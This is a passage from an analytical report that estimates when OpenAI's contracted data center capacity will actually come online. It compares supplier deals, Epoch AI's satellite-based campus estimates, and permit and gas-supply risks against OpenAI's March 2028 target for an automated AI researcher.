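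By a stricter definition, an intern must finish half of its few-day tasks with no help, and OpenAI had no such intern in October. At METR's doubling time, OpenAI's agents would reach that level between late August and late October 2027. That would move the intern's arrival back by about a year and leave only five to seven months before the researcher is due.

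## Reading delivery dates from the supply contracts

Suppliers' announcements usually give the total capacity promised to OpenAI and a start date. Yearly amounts come out later, if at all, and often only when executives answer investors' questions. A start date covers only the first racks, so a supplier can meet it by delivering a few megawatts of a deal for several gigawatts.

### Oracle

Oracle agreed in July 2025 to provide 4.5 GW of data center capacity in the United States, on top of the campus at Abilene. The press reported that OpenAI would begin paying for it in 2027. Cloud customers normally start paying once they can use the machines, so 2027 is the best estimate for the first delivery. The published terms don't give a date for the last delivery.

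The individual campuses narrow down the delivery dates a little. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* (2025), a list of sites and contracts, names Oracle as a partner at three American campuses besides Abilene: Shackelford County, Texas (1.4 GW), Port Washington, Wisconsin (about 1 GW), and Saline Township, Michigan (more than 1 GW). Together they come to at least 3.4 GW, and the New Mexico campus, at up to 1.5 GW, would more than cover the rest of the contract. In November 2025, Port Washington was the only one of these with a firm completion year, 2028. Shackelford County had an open-ended target of "2026+", and construction in Michigan had not started. So more than a fifth of the contracted capacity was at a campus that its builders did not expect to finish before 2028.

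The six Abilene buildings that Oracle had delivered by September 2026 have about 620 MW of IT power, and none of it counts toward the 4.5 GW.

### Nvidia

Nvidia's September 2025 letter of intent covered at least 10 GW. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026 on Vera Rubin, the chip generation after the B200s at Abilene. The letter had no final delivery date. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt.

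By early 2026, Nvidia's planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI had become a $30 billion equity stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). The change matters for a delivery schedule because the original plan tied Nvidia's money to gigawatts, and an ordinary shareholding doesn't. When OpenAI announced the investment in February 2026, it described using 5 GW of Vera Rubin systems, with 3 GW for inference and 2 GW for training, but didn't say how much would arrive in which year. The safest way to record this is to replace the 10 GW on the schedule with an undated 5 GW.

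In June, Tech Times reported that Vera Rubin was in production and would ship to OpenAI in the autumn. That fits the letter's start date, but a full gigawatt by the end of 2026 looks very unlikely. A gigawatt would fill about ten buildings the size of those at Abilene, where Oracle took about fifteen months from the first racks to deliver six. The first Abilene building also took about three months to fill, so systems that shipped in October would do most of their early work in 2027.

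Nvidia's clearest commitment for a later year is in Ohio, where OpenAI is leasing a campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company. Hess (2026) reported in *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales* that Nvidia is guaranteeing up to $105 billion of credit in return for being the campus's only chip supplier. OpenAI expects the first 800 MW there by 2028.

### AMD

AMD (2025) described its deal as 6 GW of chips, with a first deployment of 1 GW "set to begin in the second half of 2026". Under that wording, AMD only had to start deploying the first gigawatt by the end of 2026 and could finish later. In July 2026, AMD (2026) kept the start date and added that deployments would accelerate throughout 2027. It called the first deployment the initial phase of the 6 GW and no longer mentioned the 1 GW.

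AMD has met the start date. On November 3, its chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts that the company had begun shipping its MI455X chip in volume during the third quarter. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that OpenAI was among the customers that had already brought their first racks online. The racks are AMD's Helios system, which holds the MI455X. However, "in volume" describes AMD's total shipments, and its other lead customers included Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, so Su's remarks establish only a first set of racks for OpenAI. She expected Helios deployments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter, when Dell, HPE and other server makers begin shipping the system.

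AMD and its customers plan roughly 3 GW of deployments in total for 2027. If OpenAI took a third, it would get 1 GW and finish the first phase around the end of that year, leaving 5 GW for later. Even if it took all 3 GW, half of the contract would still be undelivered.

The 3 GW figure is better supported than a sales forecast because Su said that AMD had planned the increase jointly with its customers and knew which data centers the chips were going to. AMD has not published a 2028 amount for OpenAI, and its announcements of the deal don't include an end date for the 6 GW.

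### Broadcom

Broadcom's deal covers 10 GW of OpenAI's own chips and the networking that connects them. Broadcom planned to deploy racks from the second half of 2026 until the end of 2029, according to TheStreet Pro's *Broadcom and OpenAI Make an AI Chip Splash with Jalapeño*. Of the four main deals, it is the only one whose published terms give both a start and an end date.

The companies unveiled Jalapeño, the first of these chips, on June 24, 2026. Engineering samples were then running in a lab, and the first deployment was due by the end of the year (Broadcom, 2026). On the September 2 earnings call, chief executive Hock Tan said that Broadcom had shipped Jalapeño during the quarter ended August 2 and that shipments would continue in the next one (Broadcom, *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). He used the words "high volume" for the chips that Broadcom makes for Google and Anthropic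 but not for Jalapeño. Since the chip was still at the sample stage in late June, the quantities were probably small.

Tan also said that Jalapeño was "on track" for 1.3 GW in 2027, and that Broadcom had "line of sight" for OpenAI to deploy over 5 GW of Jalapeño and its successor in 2028. The 1.3 GW is firmer, because in June Broadcom (2026) had called it a contractual commitment within the larger agreement for 10 GW by 2029. Executives use "line of sight" for business they expect to get but may not have signed. Press accounts can leave out both this distinction and the dates. SiliconANGLE reported that the 5 GW would come sometime after 2027, while the transcript gives 2028.

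If both figures hold, at most 3.7 GW would be left for 2029. But the contract gives Broadcom until the end of 2029 to deliver all 10 GW. It could therefore deliver well under 5 GW in 2028, the year that matters most for the automated researcher, without breaking the contract or any promise it has made publicly.

Analysts on the call added up Tan's figures for all of Broadcom's large customers and got about 30 GW over 2027 and 2028. Tan said he was confident of shipping $350 billion of AI chips in that time, but that this didn't mean customers would have deployed all 30 GW (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). Unfinished buildings and the shortage of memory chips, which Broadcom doesn't supply, could delay deployment. So although Tan spoke of deployment, his figures belong in the "chips installed" stage at best.

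Financing could also delay delivery. In June Broadcom set up a financing platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to support more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. By September only $35 billion of that financing had closed, all of it for a 1 GW deployment by Anthropic.

OpenAI designed Jalapeño for inference. It can serve customers and run the agents that OpenAI's researchers use, but it is poorly suited to a record-size training run. A gigawatt of Jalapeño may therefore help research less than a gigawatt of Vera Rubin, regardless of when it arrives.

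### Other sources of capacity

Several of the older deals have a dollar value but no capacity in gigawatts. Converge Digest listed three of them in November 2025: $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, $38 billion over seven years from Amazon, and $22.4 billion from CoreWeave. Amazon aimed to have all the capacity in its deal running by the end of 2026, but the Microsoft and CoreWeave totals have no such date. Converting dollars to gigawatts would require a price per gigawatt and a payment schedule, and a guess at either could be off by a factor of two. It is therefore better to leave these deals off the calendar and include them when estimating the capacity OpenAI actually runs.

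The same list has a campus in Abu Dhabi, with a first phase of 1 GW and 200 MW of that due in 2026.

In January 2026, the AI chipmaker Cerebras agreed to provide OpenAI with 750 MW in stages through 2028. Amazon added 2 GW in the three months to late April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*.

The largest deal of 2026 is the Ohio lease from SB Energy, signed in August. The campus's computing capacity is up to roughly 8 GW, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). Deutscher's figure of 10 GW is the power supply that SB Energy plans to build for the campus. The ratio of the two figures, 1.25, is close to the usual ratio of facility power to IT power, which probably explains the gap. A delivery schedule should use the 8 GW figure.

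The two reports also differ on when the first 800 MW will come online. Bloomberg says "by 2028" and Deutscher says "in 2028". For a target in March 2028, the difference could be most of a year, and the later reading is safer. Construction then runs through 2032. If OpenAI added the other 7.2 GW at an even pace from 2029, it would get 1.8 GW a year and have about 4.4 GW by the end of 2030, and nearly half of the campus would arrive later.

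The most recent deal is much smaller but gives clearer delivery dates. In November TensorWave, a cloud company that runs only AMD chips, agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 MW across several American sites for six years. It expects to deliver the first capacity in the first half of 2027 and the full amount by early 2028, according to *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* (Dina, 2026).

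### Why the figures cannot be added

The headline figures for Oracle (4.5 GW), Nvidia (originally 10 GW), AMD (6 GW) and Broadcom (10 GW) add up to 30.5 GW. Including Amazon (2 GW), Cerebras (0.75 GW), TensorWave (0.457 GW) and the 8 GW in Ohio brings the total to about 42 GW, excluding Microsoft and CoreWeave. OpenAI's own goal for 2030 is 30 GW.

Most of the excess comes from counting the same gigawatt twice, once as a site and once as the chips inside it.

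TensorWave shows how this works:

1. AMD's deal is for 6 GW of chips.
2. TensorWave will host 0.457 GW. The chips are AMD's MI455X, and the contract falls under OpenAI's existing partnership with AMD.
3. Adding the two announcements gives 6.457 GW. The right total is still 6 GW, of which 0.457 GW now has somewhere to go.
4. The error can grow. If TensorWave rents space from a data center owner, and the owner announces its own lease, the same 457 MW would appear a third time and the sum would reach 6.914 GW.

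The TensorWave contract adds two dates to the schedule. AMD's own announcements say when OpenAI's deployment starts and that it will speed up in 2027. TensorWave's say that a specific 457 MW should begin by mid-2027 and finish by early 2028.

The larger deals overlap in the same way. Nvidia's chips will fill the Ohio campus, so the 8 GW there and any Nvidia total largely count the same machines. Broadcom expects to put Jalapeño into data centers "with Microsoft and other partners", so part of Broadcom's 10 GW may fall under the $250 billion Microsoft contract. Oracle is one of the first customers for Helios, so some of AMD's 6 GW could end up in Oracle's buildings. The "more than 20 GW" that Broadcom's financing platform is meant to support is not additional capacity either. Tan's figures for Anthropic are 1 GW in 2026, 5 GW in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028. Adding OpenAI's 1.3 GW and 5 GW gives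 22.3 GW, almost three quarters of it for Anthropic.

A better method is to keep two lists, one of chips and one of sites, and never add across them:

| Chips | GW | Sites | GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | 10 | SB Energy, Ohio | 8 |
| AMD | 6 | Oracle, other than Abilene | 4.5 |
| Nvidia, Vera Rubin | 5 | Amazon | 2 |
| Cerebras | 0.75 | Oracle, Abilene | 1.2 |
| | | TensorWave | 0.457 |
| Total | about 22 | Total | about 16 |

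Each gigawatt needs both chips and a site, so OpenAI can't run more than the shorter list allows. On paper that is the list of sites, which is more than 5 GW short of the chips. Microsoft, CoreWeave and unannounced OpenAI sites would have to make up the difference. The lists are rough. Amazon makes its own AI chips, so its 2 GW may not have room for anyone else's. Abilene's 1.2 GW is already filling with an older Nvidia generation that the chip list leaves out, so the real shortage of sites is larger.

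The power figures are also hard to compare, because the campus figures are probably all facility power, as Abilene's is, while the chip companies don't say whether theirs are facility power or IT power. If Broadcom's 1.3 GW for 2027 is facility power, it comes to about 1 GW of IT power.

### The 10 GW that OpenAI "surpassed"

On April 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had passed a 10 GW milestone that it had meant to reach by 2029. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the goal as a commitment to "securing" 10 GW of infrastructure in the United States. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) explains that this means signing contracts. OpenAI could therefore meet the goal before any of the capacity was running, and 2029 was the deadline for signing.

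Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's worldwide fleet totaled 1.9 GW four months earlier, less than a fifth of 10 GW.

OpenAI can also sign contracts much faster than its partners can build. It added more than 3 GW of contracted capacity in the 90 days before the announcement, including 2 GW from Amazon. Oracle's first six buildings at Abilene took fifteen months to fill and have a fifth of that capacity.

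More kinds of capacity now count toward the goal, too. Stargate began as a joint venture, but by April it had become a catchall brand for all of OpenAI's data center plans, according to Bloomberg Law. A cloud contract with Amazon would have looked out of place in the original venture. Rented capacity trains models as well as owned capacity does, but under the broader definition, reaching 10 GW early is weak evidence that the original building program is ahead of schedule.

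Around the time of the announcement, according to The Decoder, OpenAI had also turned down an expansion of the Abilene site, paused a British project because of energy costs and dropped one in Norway. OpenAI's post mentions none of the three. Five months earlier, Converge Digest had listed the Norwegian site with 230 MW, 100,000 Nvidia chips and a first phase in 2026. Anyone using an older list of sites should check each entry again before giving it a date.

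The post itself contains a better standard than the milestone: "what matters is capacity coming online at scale, on time".

### Promised deliveries by year

The table below lists what each supplier has promised for each year. It gives an amount only where a supplier or OpenAI has stated one for that year, or where the amount follows from the other figures. Adding the columns together would count some capacity twice, because the chips and sites overlap.

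| Supplier | Provides | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Sites with chips | Six of eight Abilene buildings by September | Payments on the 4.5 GW begin | Port Washington complete (about 1 GW) | No date | No date |
| Nvidia | Chips | First Vera Rubin systems, in autumn | No amount | Chips for Ohio's first 0.8 GW | More for Ohio | More for Ohio |
| AMD | Chips | First racks running | A share of about 3 GW for all customers | No amount | No amount | No amount |
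| Broadcom | Chips | First Jalapeño systems | 1.3 GW | Over 5 GW expected | Up to 3.7 GW | None |
| Amazon | Sites with chips | All of the $38 billion deal | No amount for the later 2 GW | No amount | No amount | No amount |
| Cerebras | Chips | Part of 0.75 GW | Part of 0.75 GW | Last of 0.75 GW | None | None |
| SB Energy | Site | None | None | 0.8 GW | About 1.8 GW at an even pace | About 1.8 GW at an even pace |
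| TensorWave | Sites for AMD chips | None | First capacity by mid-year | 0.457 GW complete early in the year | None | None |

The suppliers have mostly kept to the early delivery dates. AMD has racks running at OpenAI, Broadcom has shipped chips, and Nvidia's systems were on schedule for the autumn. But these are only the first deliveries, and none of the three companies has published how much it has delivered to OpenAI.

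For 2027, the only amounts that belong to OpenAI alone are Broadcom's 1.3 GW and whatever part of TensorWave's 457 MW arrives by December. A third of AMD's 3 GW would be 1 GW, including TensorWave's share. Nvidia is the big unknown because it could easily supply more than either Broadcom or AMD in 2027, through Oracle, Microsoft and other hosts, without an announcement that links those chips to OpenAI and to a delivery year.

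The dated amounts are largest in 2028, when Broadcom's figure alone is nearly four times its figure for 2027. This makes the comparison difficult, because the automated researcher is due at the end of that year's first quarter and a delivery dated "2028" could arrive before or after that. Broadcom also uses fiscal years, as Tan noted when he explained how many gigawatts would actually be in use. Its third quarter ended on August 2, so its fiscal 2028 starts around the beginning of November 2027.

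If Broadcom delivers exactly 5 GW at an even pace and 2028 means the calendar year, OpenAI would have 1.25 GW by the end of March. If 2028 means the fiscal year, five of the twelve months would have passed by then and OpenAI would have about 2.1 GW. Both numbers are probably too high, because deliveries of new chips usually start slowly and speed up. The chips would also need finished buildings.

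## Checking the contracts against the building sites

Satellite images and building permits show how much of the promised capacity has a building site. The best public record covers the seven Stargate campuses in the United States: Abilene, Shackelford County and Milam County in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, Port Washington in Wisconsin, Saline Township in Michigan, and Lordstown in Ohio. Epoch AI estimates the capacity and opening date of each. By its count, only Abilene was running chips in late 2026, and most of the rest will open after the automated researcher is due.

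### How Epoch AI estimates capacity

Unlike a warehouse, an AI data center has cooling units with rows of fans, backup generators lined up beside the building, and an electrical substation nearby, all visible from above. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites show when builders clear the land and finish the roofs. Epoch AI can count the fans in sharper commercial images, at 30 cm per pixel or better.

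Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so the fans can be used to estimate power. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat a unit can remove, based on the type, size and number of its fans. Multiplying that estimate by the number of units, then subtracting an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies, gives the IT power. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

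Permits also list the backup generators, and in Texas builders file an expected completion date for each building with the state's Department of Licensing and Regulation (TDLR). Companies sometimes state the number of chips. Epoch AI trusts estimates based on a chip count more than those based on cooling fans, but it rarely has a chip count.

The cooling model could in principle be off by a factor of two in either direction, but its results have fallen between 77% and 118% of the reference values that Epoch AI could find, although Epoch AI had tuned the model on some of those values. Six separate estimates for Abilene range from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The worst published mistake was at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW for a building far too small to use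 that much power.

Those ranges describe a site's size. Its opening date is harder to estimate because satellite images can show a finished roof but not whether the chips are installed. Epoch AI therefore has to assume how long that last step takes, and it has used three months at Abilene and six at Shackelford.

### Abilene, building by building

Abilene has eight buildings of 103 MW each. Crews began clearing land for the first two at the end of May 2024.

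| Date | Buildings | IT power | Confirmed or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | Inferred. Crusoe announced that the first phase was live, but images showed only one finished building |
| December 24, 2025 | 1–2 | 206 MW | Date inferred from a state filing. Oracle confirmed about 200 MW on April 22, 2026 |
| May 23, 2026 | 1–4 | 412 MW | Inferred, by allowing a month after Oracle's April statement |
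| September 10, 2026 | 1–6 | 618 MW | Confirmed by Oracle as delivered |
| November 1, 2026 | 1–8 | 824 MW | Inferred from the pace of an earlier building |

Oracle has confirmed two levels. The date for each is the latest that level could have been reached, because the chips may have been running for some weeks before Oracle mentioned them.

The inferred dates have tended to be early. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that four buildings were already running, with 0.6 GW of facility power. Five days later Oracle reported 200 MW, which is two buildings, and Epoch AI moved its date for the other two to May. That may still be too early. *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, cites a Crusoe press release as showing that buildings 3 and 4 were still not online in June.

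This matters for the November figure, because Epoch AI derived it from Building 3. In March 2026, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had looked the previous September. Epoch AI assumed Building 3 had opened seven months after that, in April, so it added seven months to March. But its table now says Building 3 opened on May 23, which would move Building 8's opening to about November 18. If Building 3 opened at the end of June, Building 8 would open in late December. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings on its September call. The safest reading is 618 MW confirmed and 824 MW likely by the end of 2026.

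The Information reported that the whole Abilene site was expected to be ready by mid-2026. In late 2025, Epoch AI projected that the site would pass 1 GW of facility power, which takes seven buildings, in July 2026. On the current estimate, it passed 1 GW around November, about four months late. According to building permits, buildings 3 and 4 were due to be completed in March 2026, but they were at least two months late.

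Cleanview also repeats a report by The Information that Abilene went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment. So even confirmed capacity isn't always available, at least at first.

### Shackelford, the campus that matters most for March 2028

Vantage, a data center developer, is building ten 140 MW buildings in Shackelford County, about 20 km from Abilene. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* estimates when each building will start operating by adding six months for testing and installation to the completion date in the TDLR filing. By this estimate, the first building will start operating on August 15, 2027, the second in October, the third in November and the fourth on February 11, 2028. The fifth will follow on March 8, bringing the campus to 700 MW. The sixth is due on April 4, four days after the latest date OpenAI's target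 could mean, and the tenth on November 11, for a total of 1,400 MW.

Epoch AI expects the campus to use a newer generation of Nvidia chips than Abilene, so with five buildings it would have about 50% more compute (1.54 million H100e against 1.02 million) despite having less power.

The 700 MW estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Oracle takes six months to fill a building. According to the filings, seven buildings are due to be finished before the end of 2027. If Oracle could fill each one in three months, as at Abilene, 980 MW would be running by the end of March 2028. If filling a building took nine months, or if construction slipped by three months, only three buildings, or 420 MW, would be running by then.

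There is some evidence for both. Vantage plans to hand over the first building in late 2026, a few months before the date in the filing. But Epoch AI's estimate already puts the first building's opening just over two years after land clearing began, compared with sixteen months at Abilene. In April 2026, Vantage was still putting up steel for the first three buildings.

### The campuses with a single date

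Epoch AI records the Doña Ana, Milam, Port Washington and Saline Township campuses as each opening in full on December 31, 2028. That is when the last building at each campus should be ready, but all four will open in stages. The projection therefore shows nothing at these sites in March 2028, even if part of a campus is running by then.

At three of the four, Epoch AI also chose the date by adding a year to an earlier one:

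- At Doña Ana (1,750 MW), a stormwater permit has construction ending on December 31, 2027. Epoch AI added a year because of the state of the site. In June 2026 it saw structural work on the main buildings but no finished roofs.
- At Milam (857 MW), Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* starts from the median time that comparable sites have taken to get from land clearing to 1 GW, which is two to two and a half years. That gives about January 1, 2028. Epoch AI then moved the date to the end of the year, reasoning that delays are more common than early finishes and that it has few examples to go on.
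- At Saline Township (988 MW), the utility DTE Energy is due to supply full power in December 2027, and it can extend that by a year. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* assumes the extension.

Epoch AI cautiously added years to its expected dates for three sites. Without those years, another 3,595 MW would be due within a day or so of New Year 2028, three months before OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher. The added years affect the March 2028 total more than anything at Abilene or Shackelford does.

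The caution looks right for Doña Ana, which has no settled gas supply, and for Saline Township. The latest image of Saline Township, from March 2026, shows groundwork for the first of three buildings, and power from DTE would be of little use without them. Milam is less clear. Abilene took about 29 months to go from land clearing to its estimated 824 MW. Clearing at Milam began in September 2025, so the same pace would give it a similar capacity in late February 2028. However, Epoch AI found in regulatory filings that SB Energy, the developer, was to deliver the first building by October 2026. If fitting it out takes six months, as at Shackelford, part of Milam could be running in the spring of 2027, though Epoch AI doesn't give the building's size.

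None of Port Washington's 902 MW is due by March. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* takes the end-2028 date from the site's environmental analysis and reports that two of the four buildings were about half roofed by late July 2026. Baxtel, a data center directory, lists the first three buildings for the third quarter of 2028 and the last for the fourth.

### Lordstown may not be a data center

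Lordstown, the smallest campus, has the earliest date after Abilene's. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Lordstown* projects 214 MW there on March 1, 2027, and reports that the roofing was mostly in place at the end of July 2026.

The evidence for Lordstown's size and opening date is thin. In September 2025 OpenAI said that Milam and Lordstown could together scale to 1.5 GW within 18 months. Epoch AI subtracted Milam's 1.2 GW, which left 0.3 GW of facility power for Lordstown, and used the end of the 18 months as the opening date. But Epoch AI also estimates that Milam will miss that schedule by 21 months, so OpenAI's statement is weak evidence of when Lordstown will open.

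The site's purpose is also uncertain. It centers on a former General Motors plant, where SoftBank and the electronics manufacturer Foxconn plan to make servers and other data center equipment. Baxtel reports that the site is now expected to produce equipment, after the city banned new data center proposals. Epoch AI identifies active construction on the data center itself in recent images, which is some evidence against that report, but a roof looks much the same whether the servers under it are running or being assembled. It is reasonable to include the 214 MW in a central estimate and leave it out of a low one.

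### Gas for the New Mexico campus

Power is the most serious cause of delay at Stargate sites. A grid connection can take years, so OpenAI's partners decided to generate much of the electricity themselves. Cleanview counts 6.8 GW of such plants, which don't have to wait for the grid but need their own fuel supply and air permits.

At Doña Ana, Oracle plans up to 2.45 GW of natural-gas fuel cells. Their gas supply depends on Green Chile, a pipeline of about 27 km that would join the existing network on state land. According to Cleanview, New Mexico's Land Office first refused the pipeline in March 2026. ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026), a Russian account of an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports a second refusal on July 14, a month before the pipeline was due to enter service under its contract.

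According to ServerNews, the alternatives have fared no better:

1. Transwestern, the pipeline company, applied to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) under a fast procedure that lets work begin if nobody objects within 60 days. FERC itself had objections, and the window for settling them closed on May 13. The full procedure takes 18 to 24 months.
2. Transwestern then looked at an exemption for small pipelines within one state, and conceded that the project doesn't qualify.
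3. A route around the state land failed because regulators or owners turned down the versions anyone had studied.
4. Trucks could bring in liquefied gas, but only enough for 100 to 200 MW. Each 100 MW would need about 55 tankers a day.

The fuel cells also had no air permit by mid-July, and the state had not set a date for the public hearing.

SemiAnalysis expects a delay of one to two years. If the full FERC review began in mid-May 2026, it would end between November 2027 and May 2028, and Transwestern would still have to build the pipeline. That rules out large-scale operation by March 2028, but not necessarily by the end of that year, because Epoch AI had already added a year to the permit date. A two-year delay from the same starting point would mean the end of 2029. Epoch AI kept the 2028 date in its July 31 update, but its stated reasons are the permit and the state of construction,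 not gas.

### Georgia and the Abilene expansion

OpenAI plans to build a $20 billion data center, Project Camellia, near the Georgia coast. On August 13, 2026, the utility Georgia Power postponed the start of a 25-year contract to supply it because state regulators had signaled that they would object to the terms. Postponing voluntarily gave the utility 12 days to settle the matter, whereas a formal objection would have brought a 30-day delay (Skibell, 2026, *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*).

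Twelve days hardly matter for a site whose power is to arrive in phases between 2028 and 2032. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) describes a more important term of the agreement, under which Georgia Power may cut the supply by up to 1,000 MW, nearly a third of the contracted 3.2 GW, when demand is high. The site's average compute will therefore be lower than the contracted power suggests.

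OpenAI dropped the Abilene expansion in March 2026 and decided to put that capacity elsewhere. In September 2025, Oracle had planned to add 600 MW there, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands Stargate With Five New Data Centers Across the US*. Epoch AI gives a larger expansion, from 1.2 to 2.1 GW of facility power. Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site with Crusoe.

OpenAI gave up an expansion of about 600 MW of IT power next to a working campus in Texas. Its total plans didn't shrink, because it replaced the expansion with capacity at sites where work had barely started. Power may have been part of the reason. The Information reported that the Texas grid operator could supply only eight buildings until new transmission lines were ready, which would take some years.

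### The search for small sites

On September 18, 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was looking for sites of 20 to 30 MW. According to 李's *OpenAI、Anthropic开始“抢小单”！AI算力争夺转向20–30MW小型数据中心*, CNBC had two sources for the search in the Nordic countries and another for talks in the United States. Four days later, Uko's English headline linked the search to gigawatt projects that "lag".

OpenAI didn't mention delays in its reply to CNBC. It said it was building a varied mix of compute and that different workloads need different infrastructure. This is plausible, since answering users' requests (inference) is easier to split across many small sites than a large training run is, and the property firm JLL expects inference to overtake training in the world's data centers by 2027. Jabez Tan, an analyst quoted in CNBC's report, says a few megawatts at a site that already has power can be more practical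 than waiting for a large block.

Both explanations probably hold, but the sites are small, and it would take five to seven of them to replace one Shackelford building. They could still help research indirectly by taking over customers' requests, which would free up more of Abilene.

### Texas permits and the 2026 elections

Texas has three of the seven campuses, and by late 2026 it had become the main source of political risk. On August 3 the state began an audit of projects waiting for a grid connection, and on September 21 it froze permits from its environmental regulator, which also put on-site power plants on hold. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, a SemiAnalysis article published two days before the midterm elections, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) call a prolonged freeze the biggest risk to their forecast.

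They consider 2027 "largely locked in" because builders have already started on about three quarters of the 33.8 GW due that year in the 20 largest states. Most of the 62.2 GW they expect nationally in 2028 had not been started. The Texas grid operator aimed to file its audit by December 10, and the interruption would be short if the freeze ended soon afterwards. Counting from September, the freeze would last about eight months if it continued through the state's legislative session, and almost a year if it continued until new rules took effect in late summer 2027.

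Shackelford is in the safer group because it is under construction, but Vantage has ordered more than 670 gas engines to power it. If those engines still need a permit, the freeze could affect the campus. An eight-month delay to every building would move the first one from August 2027 to April 2028, so nothing would be running there at the end of March 2028. This is the worst case, since a developer can often continue other work while it waits for a permit.

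Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* that Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, after a campaign that backed curbs on data centers, and that voters approved dozens of local measures against AI infrastructure. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI executives had met on November 4 to discuss whether to revise their expectations for 2027 capacity. According to Radar Digital, this came from one person familiar with the talks, and OpenAI had announced no cut, postponement or cancellation.

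Two days after the meeting, finance chief Sarah Friar told CNBC that OpenAI would press ahead with its US expansion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026). This is compatible with the Journal's report, since a company can keep building everything it has planned and still expect some of it later. Neither report gives a new date, but the Journal's is a reason to give more weight to the later dates for 2027.

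### "Ahead of schedule"

OpenAI said in *Expanding Stargate to Michigan* (October 30, 2025) that the new campus kept it "ahead of schedule" on its commitment to 10 GW and $500 billion. The site brought Stargate to more than 8 GW of planned capacity.

The claim was about plans, like the pipeline of nearly 7 GW a month earlier, and only one Abilene building was running at the time. Building schedules have mostly slipped since then, and Abilene is several months behind. Milam and Lordstown were supposed to be able to reach 1.5 GW by about March 2027, but Milam would finish about nine months after that, even without Epoch AI's extra year.

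OpenAI's partners have also shown that they can build fast. Cleanview found that Crusoe got the first two Abilene buildings running within 12 months of starting to put them up, faster than any other project Cleanview had measured. But later buildings took longer, and Amazon's grid-powered data center for Anthropic in Indiana overtook the Abilene campus. The Indiana site passed 1 GW in March 2026, when Abilene had two buildings in operation.

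### Capacity by site and date

The table at the end of this comparison uses Epoch AI's dates unadjusted, with Oracle's confirmed figure for September 2026. It leaves out the capacity OpenAI rents from Microsoft and other cloud companies. It also leaves out the two newest sites, which Epoch AI's seven campus pages don't cover. The first 800 MW of the large Ohio campus leased from SB Energy and the first power in Georgia could both arrive during 2028.

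If these dates hold, OpenAI would have about 1.7 GW of IT power at Stargate campuses at the end of March 2028. That is almost three times the September 2026 figure and a quarter of what it should have nine months later. The March total would fall to 824 MW if Shackelford is eight months late and Lordstown turns out to be only a factory. It would rise to about 2.9 GW if Oracle fills Shackelford's buildings in three months and Milam opens in full by January 2028.

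Four campuses with almost two thirds of the capacity in the December 2028 total are due on December 31, so a one-week delay at each would push up to 4.5 GW into 2029.

| Site | September 2026 (MW) | End of March 2028 (MW) | End of December 2028 (MW) | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 618 | 824 | 824 | Oracle has not confirmed buildings 7 and 8 |
| Shackelford County | 0 | 700 | 1,400 | Time to install chips; Texas permits |
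| Doña Ana County | 0 | 0 | 1,750 | Gas supply and air permit |
| Milam County | 0 | 0 | 857 | Part or all could open earlier |
| Port Washington | 0 | 0 | 902 | Final building due in the last quarter |
| Saline Township | 0 | 0 | 988 | Date of full power from DTE |
| Lordstown | 0 | 214 | 214 | May only make equipment |
| Total | 618 | 1,738 | 6,935 | |

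## Estimating total capacity and the share used for research

The Stargate campuses supply only a small part of OpenAI's computing capacity. At the end of 2025, Abilene had about 0.2 GW in use, while OpenAI put its total at about 1.9 GW. The rest was in data centers run by Microsoft, CoreWeave and other cloud companies, so an estimate of research compute has to start from company-wide totals.

### OpenAI's totals for 2023 to 2025

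In January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief reported that the company had 0.2 GW of capacity in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025 (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). Epoch AI converts these figures to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100 equivalents. Power capacity therefore roughly tripled each year, while computing capacity grew about fourfold.

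Friar didn't say whether the totals are IT power or facility power. Epoch AI assumes IT power, partly because that fits better with OpenAI's reported spending. If the totals are facility power, OpenAI had up to 30% less compute than estimated here.

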